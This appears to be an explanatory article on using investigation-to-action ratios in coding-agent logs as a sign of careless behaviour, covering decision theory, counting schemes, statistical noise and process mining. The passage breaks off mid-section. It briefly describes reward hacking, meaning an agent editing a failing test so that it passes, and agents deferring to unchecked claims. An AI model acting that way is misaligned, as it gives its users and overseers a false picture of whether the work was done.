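# Investigation-to-action ratios in AI agent logs as a sign of careless behavior

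## Agent logs and what careless action would look like in them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. Agents that write software leave a log of every search, file read, test run and edit they make. The investigation-to-action ratio is the number of calls in such a log that gather information, divided by the number that change something. A low ratio means the agent investigated little for each change it made. The measure became widely known in 2026 through a complaint that the coding agent Claude Code had begun to read fewer files for each edit. Whether a low ratio is a sign of carelessness depends on what the log records and what counts as carelessness.

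### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a program called a scaffold (also called a framework or harness), which gives the model a list of its tools, runs the calls it writes, and returns the results as text. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes Claude Code as the layer that "provides the tools and manages the context the model sees". The context is all the text the model receives before it writes its next reply.

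A run begins with a request, such as a bug report. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call. The scaffold runs the call and adds the output to the context, which the model reads before writing its next call. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, and the state of the files at that point is the agent's final change. Anthropic gives developers a short example in which a user asks Claude, its model, to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and Claude ends the run with a closing sentence after five tool calls.

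Agents' tools vary widely. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built one of the first scaffolds for software repair, with special commands for finding files, searching them, viewing them a hundred lines at a time and replacing a range of lines. They found that small changes to these commands altered how much the agent investigated. When the search tool showed matches one by one, the agent tended to go through all of them, and it solved 12.0 percent of a set of 300 tasks. It solved 15.7 percent with no special search commands and 18.0 percent with a search that returned a short summary. Agentless, one of several scaffolds that *SWE-MILE* (2026) compares, leaves the agent less choice, with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. At the other extreme, mini-SWE-agent gives the model only bash, the ordinary command line, so searches, reads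 and edits all appear in the log as calls to the same tool.

The full ordered log of one run is its trajectory. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define it as a sequence of triples,

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)],

where t is a thought (the model's stated reasoning), a is an action such as running a test, and r is the result that comes back. Claude Code writes such a record to a plain text file on the user's own machine, which is why private users as well as researchers can count what their agents did.

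Here is an invented but ordinary trajectory, with the thoughts left out. A customer has complained that an invoice is one cent short.

| Call | What the agent does | What comes back | Kind of call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests | The invoice test fails by one cent | Checking |
| 2 | Searches for the function that rounds totals | It sits in `billing.py`; `report.py` also uses it | Investigative |
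| 3 | Reads `billing.py` | The function drops fractions of a cent | Investigative |
| 4 | Edits `billing.py` so that it rounds properly | The edit succeeds | State-changing |
| 5 | Runs the tests | The invoice test passes; a report test now fails | Checking |
| 6 | Reads `report.py` | It adds a cent to make up for the old fault | Investigative |
| 7 | Edits `report.py` to remove the extra cent | The edit succeeds | State-changing |
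| 8 | Runs the tests | Everything passes | Checking |

Investigative calls gather information without changing the task's files. State-changing calls alter files, data or systems. Checking calls run the tests or the program to see whether something works. This log has three investigative calls to two state-changing ones, or six to two if checking calls count as investigative.

Call 4 may have been careless, because the agent edited the shared function without opening `report.py`, which its search had already found. But a test caught the problem at once, and the repair took three more calls. Without a test for the report, the same edit would have put wrong figures into somebody's accounts, and the log would have looked cleaner, with five calls and no failure after the edit.

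Real trajectories can differ more starkly. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared two agents on the same scaffold and task, a one-line repair to how the web framework Django formats decimal numbers. The agent running Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions. It browsed the code, reproduced the bug, edited the source once and then verified the edit several times. The agent running GPT-4 took 36 actions. It found the correct file, edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Only Claude's change solved the task. The two runs were almost equal in length but differed in the kinds of calls the agents made.

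### How a benchmark decides whether the agent was right

That Django task comes from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind much of the research on agent logs. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each built from a real bug report or request that programmers had already addressed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. It does not see the tests that will grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already passed and must still pass, which guards against fixes that break something else. A task counts as resolved if the agent's final change passes all the tests.

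OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after having three expert engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removing the faulty ones. It has since abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models could not reliably solve and found that at least 59.4 percent had material faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentions, and others checked for behavior that the issue didn't ask for. OpenAI also describes a similar fault outside this benchmark, in a coding task whose hidden tests require two leading spaces where the example in the prompt has one. Every leading model in the audit could reproduce some of the benchmark's original fixes or issue texts from memory, because they had been trained on them.

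Faulty tests and memorized fixes both complicate comparisons between how much an agent investigates and whether it succeeds. A faulty test can fail a run in which the agent investigated thoroughly. A model that has memorized the fix can pass after reading very little, and its log will look like careless action that happened to succeed. Comparing passing and failing runs is still informative, but the "resolved" label is noisy.

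### Carelessness and the value of looking

Carelessness here means acting on less evidence than a decision called for, given its stakes and the effort of investigating further. It depends on the agent's situation when it acted, not on the outcome. The mathematician William Clifford argued for this view in his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. He describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old vessel and sends it to sea without an inspection. The ship sinks, but Clifford says the owner would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely; he "would only have been not found out". The owner was also sincere, which Clifford thought was no defense. Likewise, an agent that is sure of its edit without grounds to be sure is still careless.

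Clifford argued that someone too busy to look into a question should have no time to believe either, though he allowed that people must often act on probabilities. An agent needs a more forgiving standard because every call takes time and costs money. Decision theory offers one in the value of information, which is how much checking something is expected to improve the decision that follows.

Suppose an agent has an edit ready that has a 0.7 probability of being right. A wrong edit takes 20 minutes to find and undo, so the expected loss from making the edit now is 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes. Reading one more file takes a minute and would raise the probability to 0.9, which lowers the expected loss to 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes. An agent that skips the read is careless, because one minute of reading would save an expected 4 minutes of repair.

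Now let the agent be surer to begin with, so that the same read only lifts the probability from 0.97 to 0.98. It saves 0.01 × 20 minutes, or 12 seconds, and costs 60. Here the agent should go ahead without looking. But let the edit be to a payment system, where a mistake costs 1,000 minutes, and the same tiny improvement saves 10 minutes, so the agent should read the file after all. In general, with p the probability of being right before the look, q the probability after it, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of the look, looking pays when

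(q − p) × L > c.

In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) give the general form of the rule, which goes back to the decision theorist Ronald Howard in 1966. The agent should choose the way of gathering evidence that gives its later decision the highest expected value, minus the time and other resources the gathering takes. Acting at once is also an option, with nothing subtracted. They stress that the value depends on the agent. A file may contain information that is new to one model but already known to a more knowledgeable one, in which case only the first model should spend a minute reading it.

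Could q ever be lower than p, so that looking made things worse? A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 says no, within limits. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof, which turns on the order of two operations. Let g(k, j) be the utility of act j if the look has result k, weighted by the probability of that result. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

An agent that investigates first can choose the best action for what it finds, instead of settling on one action for every possible result. Investigating therefore has value when different results would lead to different actions, and none when the agent would do the same thing whatever it found. Rereading a file has no value if the agent has forgotten nothing and nothing has changed, but it raises the investigation-to-action ratio as much as the first reading did.

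Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions, and coding agents can break each of them. The first is that looking takes no time or resources, which is never quite true. The second is that looking leaves the situation unchanged. Skyrms gives the example of a film comedian who lights a match to make sure it is dry, and an agent that tests a deletion script on the live database makes much the same mistake. The third is that the agent makes proper use of what it finds. An agent that opens the right file but ignores the contents gains nothing, even though the read appears in its log.

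How much a careful agent should investigate therefore depends on every term in the rule. In the first example, a second file might raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.94, and a third from 0.94 to 0.96, with each taking a minute to read. If a mistake wastes 20 minutes, reading the second file saves only 48 seconds on average, less than the minute it takes, so the careful agent reads one file and edits. If a mistake wastes 1,000 minutes, the second file saves 40 minutes on average and the third saves 20, so the careful agent reads all three before editing. The right ratio for the same edit is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so no single ratio indicates care across all tasks.

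Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, reach the same conclusion with a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize. The agent may guess a box at any time or check one first, but each check multiplies the prize by a fixed factor below 1. The best policy is to guess as soon as the probability that some box holds the prize exceeds that factor. If each check shrinks the prize by 5 percent (a factor of 0.95), an agent that is 70 percent sure should check. If each check shrinks it by 40 percent (a factor of 0.6), the same agent should guess. Ding and colleagues observe that real agents often follow a static policy instead. SWE-agent, for example, starts by reading through the codebase whatever the task. An agent with such a habit may be wasteful on one task and careless on another, even though its investigation-to-action ratio is the same on both.

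The agent also has to estimate p, its own chance of being right, and models can be very bad at this. Ding and colleagues report that, on a set of factual questions, a model's stated confidence differed from its real accuracy by 0.618 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a statistical correction reduced the gap to 0.029. An agent that puts its chances at 0.97 when the evidence supports 0.7 can follow the rule and still skip a read that it should make. Skipping that read is also careless under the definition above, in the sense Clifford described.

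Investigating too much is also a fault, and researchers train agents to avoid it. *CaRT* (2025) has the model choose at each step whether to continue or stop. In a medical example, the model should give a diagnosis as soon as it has enough answers. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the questions an agent asks its user, since many questions will annoy the user, but the result may be an unpleasant surprise if the agent asks none.

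### What resembles carelessness

A failed task does not show that the agent was careless, because the agent may have been unable to do better. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all 19 agents in their study failed, even though each needs only a few changed lines and human annotators estimated that it would take under an hour. The best agents found the right file in all twelve. One task involved a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution on some screens and doubled it again after the user saved and reloaded the figure. The fix is to save the original value, which takes three lines. The best agent took 61 steps, opened the right file and understood the doubling, but then tried to prevent it by changing four files that deal with the display. In most of the twelve tasks, agents likewise looked in the right place but drew the wrong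 conclusion. A few of the twelve may be bad tasks, since tasks with faulty tests are likely to be among those that no agent solves. The GPT-4 run with 28 syntax errors is harder to classify. Editing repeatedly without running the tests looks careless, but more reading would not help a model that cannot produce a valid edit.

An agent may also have good reason to investigate little. Fixing a spelling mistake in a comment doesn't require reading the rest of the codebase. Or the agent may already know the relevant file, because the user pasted it into the request or because the agent read it earlier in the session. A count of only the calls since the latest request would then show an edit with no read before it.

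Low effort can also be deliberate. Anthropic lets developers set an effort level, which controls how much reasoning the model applies, and recommends a low one for simple, well-defined jobs to save money and time. If the agent then does less work than the task needed, the person who chose the setting took that risk. The log may look the same as one from an agent that misjudged the task on its own.

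Deference is another kind of misconduct that overlaps with carelessness. An agent defers when it acts on a claim by the user, a document or another agent without checking it, even though a check was available and worth the effort. For example, an agent that is told "the bug is in the login code" and rewrites that code without reading it is deferring, whether or not the user was right.

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting how success is measured instead of doing the task. An agent that makes a failing test pass by editing the test is reward hacking, and it may have studied the test closely to do so.

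### From a low ratio to a careless agent

The case for reading carelessness off the ratio can now be put as an argument with four premises.

1. A careless agent gathers less evidence before acting than it should.
2. Gathering evidence appears in the log as investigative calls.
3. A ratio of counts keeps what matters about those calls.
4. Differences in the ratio come from care, and not from the task, the model or the tools.

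Therefore a low ratio signals carelessness and predicts its results.

Premise 1 follows from the definition. But it is about an agent gathering less evidence than it *should* have, and a log can only show that one agent gathered less than another. The other three premises have to connect these two claims, and all three are disputed.

Liu and colleagues reject premise 2 almost explicitly: "Purpose is not visible in an action's surface form." They draw on cognitive science, which distinguishes epistemic actions, which improve the evidence for a later choice, from pragmatic actions, which advance the task itself. Turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see its far side is epistemic, while turning one face is usually pragmatic. But the kind of tool an agent uses does not determine which type of action it is taking. An agent that writes a small script to reproduce a bug creates a file in order to learn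 something, while one that opens ten files out of habit may learn nothing relevant to its edit. To tell such cases apart, Liu and colleagues propose logging the pending decision, the evidence before and after each action, and what the agent expected to gain.

Counts of tool calls can understate how much an agent investigated. Anthropic divides Claude Code's tools into those that only read and those that modify state, and puts the command line in the second group, so a count by tool name would treat a command that merely prints a file as an action. Claude can also delegate work to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. Anthropic notes that only a summary returns to the main conversation, so a count of that conversation's calls would miss whatever the subagent read.

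Premise 3 is doubtful because a ratio doesn't depend on the order of the calls or their targets. If call 3 in the invoice log came last, so that the agent edited `billing.py` before reading it, the ratio would still be three to two. It would also be the same if the agent had read two irrelevant files instead of the two it needed.

The dispute over premise 4 is the most serious because the premise has to rule out every confounder, meaning any third factor that affects both the ratio and the outcome and so makes them look connected. Hard tasks may require more reading and also produce more failures. A stronger model may read more and also write better code for unrelated reasons. Mehtiyev and Assunção object to earlier comparisons of successful and failed runs because they mixed easy tasks with hard ones.

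Even if all four premises held, the prediction in the conclusion would be rough. The agent that skipped the one-minute read in the example above was careless, but its edit was still right seven times in ten. Even a perfect measure of care therefore could not reliably predict the outcome of a single run. It could predict the failure rate over many runs, but only if the stakes, tasks and agents were similar enough to compare.

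## How to count investigation and action

The invoice log gave a ratio of three to two, or six to two if test runs count as investigation. Anyone comparing agents has to decide how to classify test runs, and settle several other questions, before counting. Researchers and users settle these questions differently, so ratios for the same log can differ by a factor of two or more.

### The measures in use

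Let R be the number of file reads in a log, S the number of searches, E the number of edits to existing files, W the number of files the agent wrote in full, and N the total number of calls.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Read-to-edit ratio | R / E |
| Research-to-mutation ratio | (R + S) / (E + W) |
| Read share | R / N |
| Step of the first edit | Position in the log of the first state-changing call |
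| Opening edit share | State-changing calls among the first ten steps, divided by 10 |

The read-to-edit ratio is the easiest to compute, because many scaffolds have one tool for reading and another for editing. On *IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that gives models the tools of a code editor, it ranged from 1.70 to 5.29 across models. But the ratio leaves out searches. It also leaves out changes made by rewriting a whole file, so an agent that rewrote ten files and edited one would be counted as making one edit.

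The research-to-mutation ratio fills both gaps. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a complaint about Claude Code, gives both ratios for the same logs. Between an early and a later period, reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0 and research per mutation from 8.7 to 2.8. Both fell by about two thirds, so the choice of formula changed the level but hardly affected the trend. The trends won't always match so closely. Whole-file writes rose from 4.9 to 10.0 percent of mutations between the two periods, and such a shift by itself raises reads per edit, because whole-file writes aren't counted as edits.

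Some researchers divide the number of changes by the number of investigation steps. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) compares 1,401 edits and creations of technical documents with 1,615 reads and searches, and reports a rate of 0.87. The same counts give an investigation-to-action ratio of 1.15.

A share has the advantage of staying between 0 and 1. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, use shares to compare 143,209 runs. Their exploration share is the number of directory listings, searches and reads divided by all the operations that the scaffold executed, excluding commands that their program could not recognize or that did not touch the code. The weakness of a share is that the denominator also includes tests and other operations, so an agent can lower its read share just by running more tests.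 A share can also hide a change in the balance between reads and file changes. When they raised the effort setting of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to extra high, its read share barely moved, from 23.2 to 25.2 percent, while its share of file changes fell from 19.9 to 15.4 percent. Reads per change therefore rose from about 1.2 to 1.6.

Only the last two measures show whether the agent looked before it acted. Mehtiyev and Assunção use both and find that they correlate with success across agents. In their data, an agent running Claude 3 Opus makes its first edit at step 0, while one running Claude 4 Sonnet makes its first edit at step 9.5 on average. An observer can compute either measure during the run. Neither covers what happens later, so an agent that reads for ten steps and then edits for fifty without reading looks careful.

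Other studies, such as *RepoMirage* (2026), divide the position of the first edit by the length of the run, which can change how models compare. nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* examines 730 runs each by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and finds that Sonnet starts editing 35 percent of the way through a run and GPT-5 halfway. But Sonnet's runs averaged 77.5 steps and GPT-5's 59.5, which puts the first edit near step 27 for Sonnet and step 30 for GPT-5. Most of the gap between the percentages comes from the end of the run, where Sonnet tested its work at length and GPT-5 hardly did.

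### Sorting the calls

All five formulas require sorting the calls into types first. Bouzenia and Pradel use eight types, and Mehtiyev and Assunção use thirteen. TraceProbe, a program that Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) present in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, uses nine.

| Scheme | Gathering information | Changing files | Checking | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzenia and Pradel | Explore, locate, search | Generate fix, refactor | Reproduce, run tests | Explain |
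| Mehtiyev and Assunção | Browse a whole file, read part of a file, search | Clean edit, edit with syntax error, edit with import error, repeat edit of a file | Test passed, test failed, runtime error, reproduction script | Environment setup, general |
| Shu and colleagues | File read, search, fetch, navigate | File write | (under "command") | Command, sub-agent, plan, reason |

Bouzenia and Pradel sorted calls to familiar tools by rule and the remaining calls, such as terminal commands, by hand. They could not categorize 8.3 percent of the actions. Sorting by hand can handle unusual commands, but it was practical because they had only 120 runs. Their categories also don't correspond exactly to reads and edits. "Explore" includes listing a directory as well as reading a file, and "reproduce" means writing a test that shows the bug, which is investigation but also changes files.

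Mehtiyev and Assunção's rules take into account the result of a call as well as the call itself. In the Django run where GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors, each broken edit gets its own symbol. A plain count would give that run a very low ratio without showing that the edits were invalid. Failed edits belong in the count if the goal is to measure how readily the agent acted, but not if it is to measure how much the agent changed.

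TraceProbe also labels the effect of each action. A write "survived" if it lasted to the end of the run and was "reverted" if a later write to the same file replaced it. A read or search is "justified" if its target was relevant to the task and "off-anchor" if it succeeded but its target was not relevant. A command that validates the change is also "justified". Any action can be labeled "failed", and successful planning or navigation is labeled "recorded". With these labels, an analyst could divide justified reads by surviving writes and ignore the other actions.

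That would remove a lot of padding, but it would penalize some careful work. On a benchmark, the relevant files are those the reference fix changes. If an agent opens another file to check whether its edit will break anything there, and finds that it won't, that read counts as off-anchor. Outside a benchmark there is no reference fix, and TraceProbe infers relevance partly from the agent's own surviving writes. An agent that edits the wrong file may then get credit for reading it. Shu and colleagues caution that the labels do not show whether an action was correct.

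Rules also misclassify some calls. Badertdinov and Golubev tested their rules by having six language models classify 500 calls and keeping the answers on which at least five agreed. Their program matched those answers on the kind of operation 82.4 percent of the time. The sample deliberately included rare and ambiguous commands, so the error rate on everyday calls may be lower.

Misclassified calls affect the ratio mainly through the denominator, which is smaller because agents edit less often than they investigate. Suppose a log has 60 investigative calls and 15 state-changing ones, a ratio of 4.0. Counting five edits as reads would raise the ratio to 65/10 = 6.5, and counting five reads as edits would lower it to 55/20 = 2.75.

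### One log under five definitions

Imagine that a user asks an agent to rename a setting throughout a program. The agent makes 15 calls:

- a sub-agent, which reads six files to find where the setting occurs;
- two searches with the Grep tool;
- four reads with the Read tool;
- one shell command, `cat`, which prints a file;
- one shell command, `sed -i`, which replaces text inside a file;
- two changes with the Edit tool;
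- one new file with the Write tool;
- three test runs.

| Definition | Investigative | State-changing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-to-edit, by tool name | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Reads and searches over edits and writes, by tool name | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| The same, with shell commands sorted by what they do | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |
| The same, with test runs as investigation | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| The same, with the sub-agent's reads | 16 | 4 | 4.0 |

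The first two ratios match only because the agent happened to make two searches for its one write. The agent's conduct is the same in every row, yet the highest ratio is more than twice the lowest.

The position measures also depend on how the log records the sub-agent's reads. Suppose the agent starts by calling the sub-agent, makes its first edit at call 8, and then does another read and a test at calls 9 and 10. One of the first ten calls is an edit, so the opening edit share is 10 percent. If the log also lists the sub-agent's six reads individually, the first edit moves to call 14 and the opening edit share drops to zero.

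For judging care, there is a good case for sorting the shell commands, including the sub-agent, and counting test runs separately. That gives 13/4 = 3.25 investigative calls and 3/4 = 0.75 checking calls per change. A combined figure would hide differences like the one nilenso found, where Sonnet 4.5 made about three verification steps per edit, while GPT-5 made one for every three edits but read more.

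### What the shell hides

The shell accounts for two calls in the invented log, not counting tests. In real logs, it often accounts for most calls. SyFI TraceLab, a collection of coding-agent logs at the University of Washington, contains about 159,000 calls to Claude Code's shell tool, Bash, compared with 64,000 to Read and 37,000 to Edit. Dividing Read calls by Edit calls gives 1.7, but that ratio excludes Bash, the tool the agents used most.

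The share of reads and edits that a count by tool name misses depends on the scaffold. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 90.5 percent of its reads and 92.4 percent of its edits with the dedicated tools in Claude Code. In a generic scaffold modeled on SWE-agent, the same model made only 5.5 percent of its reads and 37.0 percent of its edits with dedicated tools. If it made exactly two reads per edit in both scaffolds, a count by tool name would give a ratio of 2 × 90.5/92.4 = 1.96 in Claude Code and 2 × 5.5/37.0 = 0.30 in the generic scaffold. The model would look reckless in the generic scaffold only because of its choice of tools. GPT-5.5 made none of its reads with a dedicated tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so its ratio by tool name would be zero however much it read.

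An agent's preference for the shell can also change while the scaffold stays the same. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model at Microsoft in five stages, rewarding it for fixes that passed hidden tests. The scaffold offered the same five tools throughout: read, write, edit, a tool for finding files by name, and Bash. During the second stage, Bash grew from 54.8 to 74.6 percent of calls. A count by tool name would have covered nearly half of the agent's calls at the start of that stage but only a quarter at the end. A fall in Read calls could mean that the agent had stopped looking at files or had learned to look at them with `cat`.

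In the third stage, Kim and colleagues began to penalize long outputs, and the trend reversed. Bash fell from 81.9 to 66.1 percent of calls, while Read rose from 5.5 to 14.8 percent and Edit from 11.9 to 18.3. The read-to-edit ratio by tool name rose from 0.46 to 0.81, but the agent may not have become more careful, because it could also read files through Bash. Total calls fell from 52.2 to 38.6 per run, with about three more Read calls and about seventeen fewer Bash calls. If more than three of the lost Bash calls had printed files, the agent was reading less at the end of the stage than at the beginning. When Kim and colleagues moved the finished model to mini-SWE-agent, where Bash is the only tool, it still solved 56.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, though its read-to-edit ratio by tool name would be undefined because there are no Read or Edit calls to count.

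An analyst has to look inside the shell commands to tell investigation from action. Finding those commands takes some care, since SyFI TraceLab lists four names for the shell tool across Claude Code and Codex. Most researchers then match patterns such as `cat` for a read or `sed -i` for an edit. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) also considers each command's observed effect on the files, which catches changes that the command's name would not reveal. Some commands fit more than one type. A single command can read a file, edit it and run the tests. A search that prints the matching lines also shows the agent part of a file, and *RepoMirage* counts that file as accessed, but not a file whose name only appeared in a directory listing.

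The ratio also depends on which file changes count as action. In nilenso's data, Sonnet 4.5 made about 12,400 successful reads and 5,850 changes to files other than tests, a ratio of 2.1, which is close to GPT-5's 2.4. But Sonnet also created or edited about 3,800 test, verification and reproduction files, compared with fewer than 800 for GPT-5. Counting those as changes lowers Sonnet's ratio to 1.3 and GPT-5's only to 2.1, which makes Sonnet look hasty because it wrote more tests.

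### Calls that are hard to place

A test run usually only reports results, but some tests rewrite their own expected results or fill a database. In the renaming example, if the three test runs changed files and the analyst moved them to the denominator, the third row of the table would become 7/7 = 1.0. Code formatters raise the same problem. Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* describes a 31-hour session with 331 calls to `ruff`, which can either report style faults or rewrite the code to remove them. The session also had 990 Edit calls, so the way the `ruff` calls are classified could shift the ratio considerably.

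**Whole files and slices.** An agent that reads a 600-line file in six slices makes six reads, while one that opens the whole file makes one and gets the same information. Badertdinov and Golubev found that, in the generic scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.9 percent of its reads with a command that prints a chosen range of lines, compared with 57.7 percent for Opus 5. Counting lines read instead of calls would remove this effect, but it would also give a higher investigation count to an agent that opened enormous files it didn't need. Mehtiyev and Assunção at least distinguish the two habits by using separate symbols for whole-file and partial reads.

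An agent doesn't need to reread a file that is still in its context, but its edit may still be counted as one made without reading. benvanik counts an edit as unread when the file does not appear in the agent's "recent tool history", so the result depends on how far back "recent" goes. The scaffold can also force a read. In Rhizome Lab's session, Claude Code refused nine attempts to change a file because the agent hadn't read it yet. A read that follows such a refusal results as much from the scaffold's check as from the model's caution.

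**Repeated reads.** In *SWE-Trail* (2026), between 44 and 48 percent of file reads were of files the agent had already opened in the same run. Counting only distinct files would cut a ratio of 4.0 to a little over 2. But that would be too strict, because *SWE-Trail* counts reads after an edit as repeats, even though the text may have changed.

An agent may also reread a file because it has lost the earlier text. When a session grows too long for the model's context, the scaffold replaces the history with a summary. This happened 2.28 times on average in the Claude Code sessions and 4.16 times in the Codex sessions that SyFI TraceLab analyzed. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, each summary removed 90 to 96 percent of the context. The scaffold summarized in 87 percent of runs with a context of about 16,000 tokens, and in 4 percent of runs with a context four times as large. An agent with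 a small context may therefore need to reread a lot to recover what it lost. A fair rule would count a repeated read as new investigation only if the file had changed or the scaffold had summarized the context since the last read.

A ratio computed from the main log alone leaves out reads by sub-agents, and the omission grows with the number of sub-agents. Rhizome Lab's main log has 644 Read calls and 990 Edit calls, a ratio of 0.65. The session also used 15 sub-agents, which edited nothing and read between 11 and 27 times each. Adding those reads raises the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.1. In benvanik's March logs, sub-agents made 26 percent of all requests to the model.

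A model can issue several tool calls in parallel in one reply. If an agent reads five files at once and then edits, its first edit comes at call 6 but in reply 2. Kim and colleagues retrained their model to issue parallel calls more often, raising the rate from 1.71 to 17.7 percent, and the average run shrank from 53.5 steps to 36.6. A measure based on steps would show this as a change in how long the agent investigated. Log formats can also hide parallel calls. Rhizome Lab reports that almost every turn held only one call, but Claude Code's log splits each reply into pieces. The session's 3,853 tool calls came from 3,716 replies, so some replies must have held more than one.

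**Failed calls.** An attempt to open a file that doesn't exist gives the agent little evidence. In nilenso's data, 2,748 of GPT-5's keyword searches failed and 6,499 worked. Badertdinov and Golubev include failed attempts in their totals but not in most of their counts of changes to the code. An analyst could reasonably include or exclude failed calls, but should treat reads and edits alike.

### Zeros, averages and short runs

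Even when every call is classified correctly, the ratio is undefined if the agent changes nothing, as when a user only asks a question. Dropping such runs discards cases in which the agent investigated a problem and rightly left the code alone. One fix is to add ½ to both counts, giving (I + ½)/(A + ½), where I is the number of investigative calls and A is the number of state-changing calls. Five reads and no edits then give 11, and fifty reads and no edits give 101. Another option is the share I/(I + A), but it is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the agent read.

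There are two ways to average the ratio over several runs. If an agent makes 20 reads and one edit in one run, and 10 reads and 10 edits in another, the mean of the two ratios is (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5, but the ratio of the totals is 30/11 ≈ 2.7. A few runs with hardly any edits can dominate the mean, because it weights all runs equally. The ratio of totals weights each run by its number of edits, so a few long editing sessions can dominate it.

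benvanik's figures show how large the gap can be. The weekly read-to-edit ratios began at 21.8, 6.3 and 5.2, which average 11.1. For roughly the same stretch, the pooled figure is 6.6. The week at 21.8 contained only three days of logs, so it counts for a third of the average but probably for few of the edits. An analyst who took 11.1 as the starting point would report a much steeper fall from the same data.

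Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids a problem with the ordinary mean, which can give a different picture depending on which count is divided by which. Suppose one run has four reads per edit and another has four edits per read. The mean is (4 + ¼)/2 ≈ 2.1 for both the read-to-edit ratio and the edit-to-read ratio, so the agent can appear to mostly read or mostly edit. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1 either way. Logarithms also treat a halving and a doubling as changes of equal size, which suits a quantity that people usually describe in multiples.

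Short runs are noisy however one averages them. Imagine an agent that makes only reads and edits, and whose every call has a two-thirds chance of being a read, so that its true ratio is 2. In a run of six calls, it will show a ratio of exactly 2 only a third of the time. It will show 5 in 26 percent of runs, 1 or less in 32 percent, and in 9 percent it will make no edit at all. For larger counts, the standard error of the logarithm is roughly

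√(1/I + 1/A).

The 95 percent range around a ratio of 2 runs from 1.7 to 2.4 with 400 reads and 200 edits, but from 0.4 to 11 with four reads and two edits. A ratio from one short run is therefore almost no evidence of the agent's habits.

Real logs are noisier still, because calls of the same kind come in bursts. On *IDE-Bench*, a search of the codebase was followed immediately by another 81.5 percent of the time. A hundred calls therefore carry less information than a hundred independent draws would. Analysts usually account for this by resampling whole runs or tasks instead of single calls. They draw the runs or tasks at random many times, recompute the measure each time and look at how much it varies.

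Badertdinov and Golubev checked how well this works by comparing agents with themselves. They split repeated runs of the same agent on the same tasks into two halves and used resampling to look for differences significant at the 95 percent level. For the exploration share, they found a false difference in 5.97 percent of splits, close to the 5 percent expected by chance. But they were tracking six measures, and at least one showed a false difference in 30.53 percent of splits. A user who tracks that many measures on an unchanged agent should expect an apparent change in about three out of ten comparisons.

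## The order of calls and the methods of process mining

The investigation-to-action ratio leaves out the order of the calls, no matter how many runs an analyst averages over. Suppose two agents get the same request to raise an online shop's free-shipping threshold. The threshold appears in `cart.py`, which calculates the charge, and in `email.py`, which writes the confirmation message.

| Call | Run A | Run B |
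|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads `cart.py` | Edits `cart.py` |
| 2 | Reads `email.py` | Runs the tests |
| 3 | Edits `cart.py` | Reads `cart.py` |
| 4 | Edits `email.py` | Edits `cart.py` |
| 5 | Runs the tests | Edits `email.py` |
| 6 | Reads `cart.py` | Runs the tests |
| 7 | Edits `cart.py` | Reads `email.py` |
| 8 | Runs the tests | Reads `cart.py` |

Runs A and B each have three reads, three edits and two test calls, so the read-to-edit ratio is 1 in both. But the agent in run A read both files before editing either, while the agent in run B edited each file before reading it. The position of the first edit separates the runs (call 3 in A, call 1 in B) but leaves out everything after it. Describing the order of a whole run takes other methods, most of them from process mining, which reconstructs how work proceeds from computer records of it.

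### From a log to a graph

Process mining developed around business records such as insurance claims and purchase orders. It analyzes event logs. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) defines an event log as a collection of cases, each an ordered sequence of events. In an insurer's log, a case might be one claim, and an event might be the appointment of an assessor. In a coding agent's log, a case is usually one run and an event is one call.

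Raw events vary too much to compare, since hardly any two searches use the same words. The analyst therefore maps each event to an activity, meaning a type of step such as "read" or "edit". A ratio requires the same sorting of calls, and sorting mistakes affect the results of both methods.

The simplest model of a process is a directly-follows graph. It has a node for each activity, and an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever comes immediately after the first. Writing R for a read, E for an edit and T for a test, run A is R R E E T R E T and run B is E T R E E T R R. Going through each run pair by pair gives the number of times each arrow occurs:

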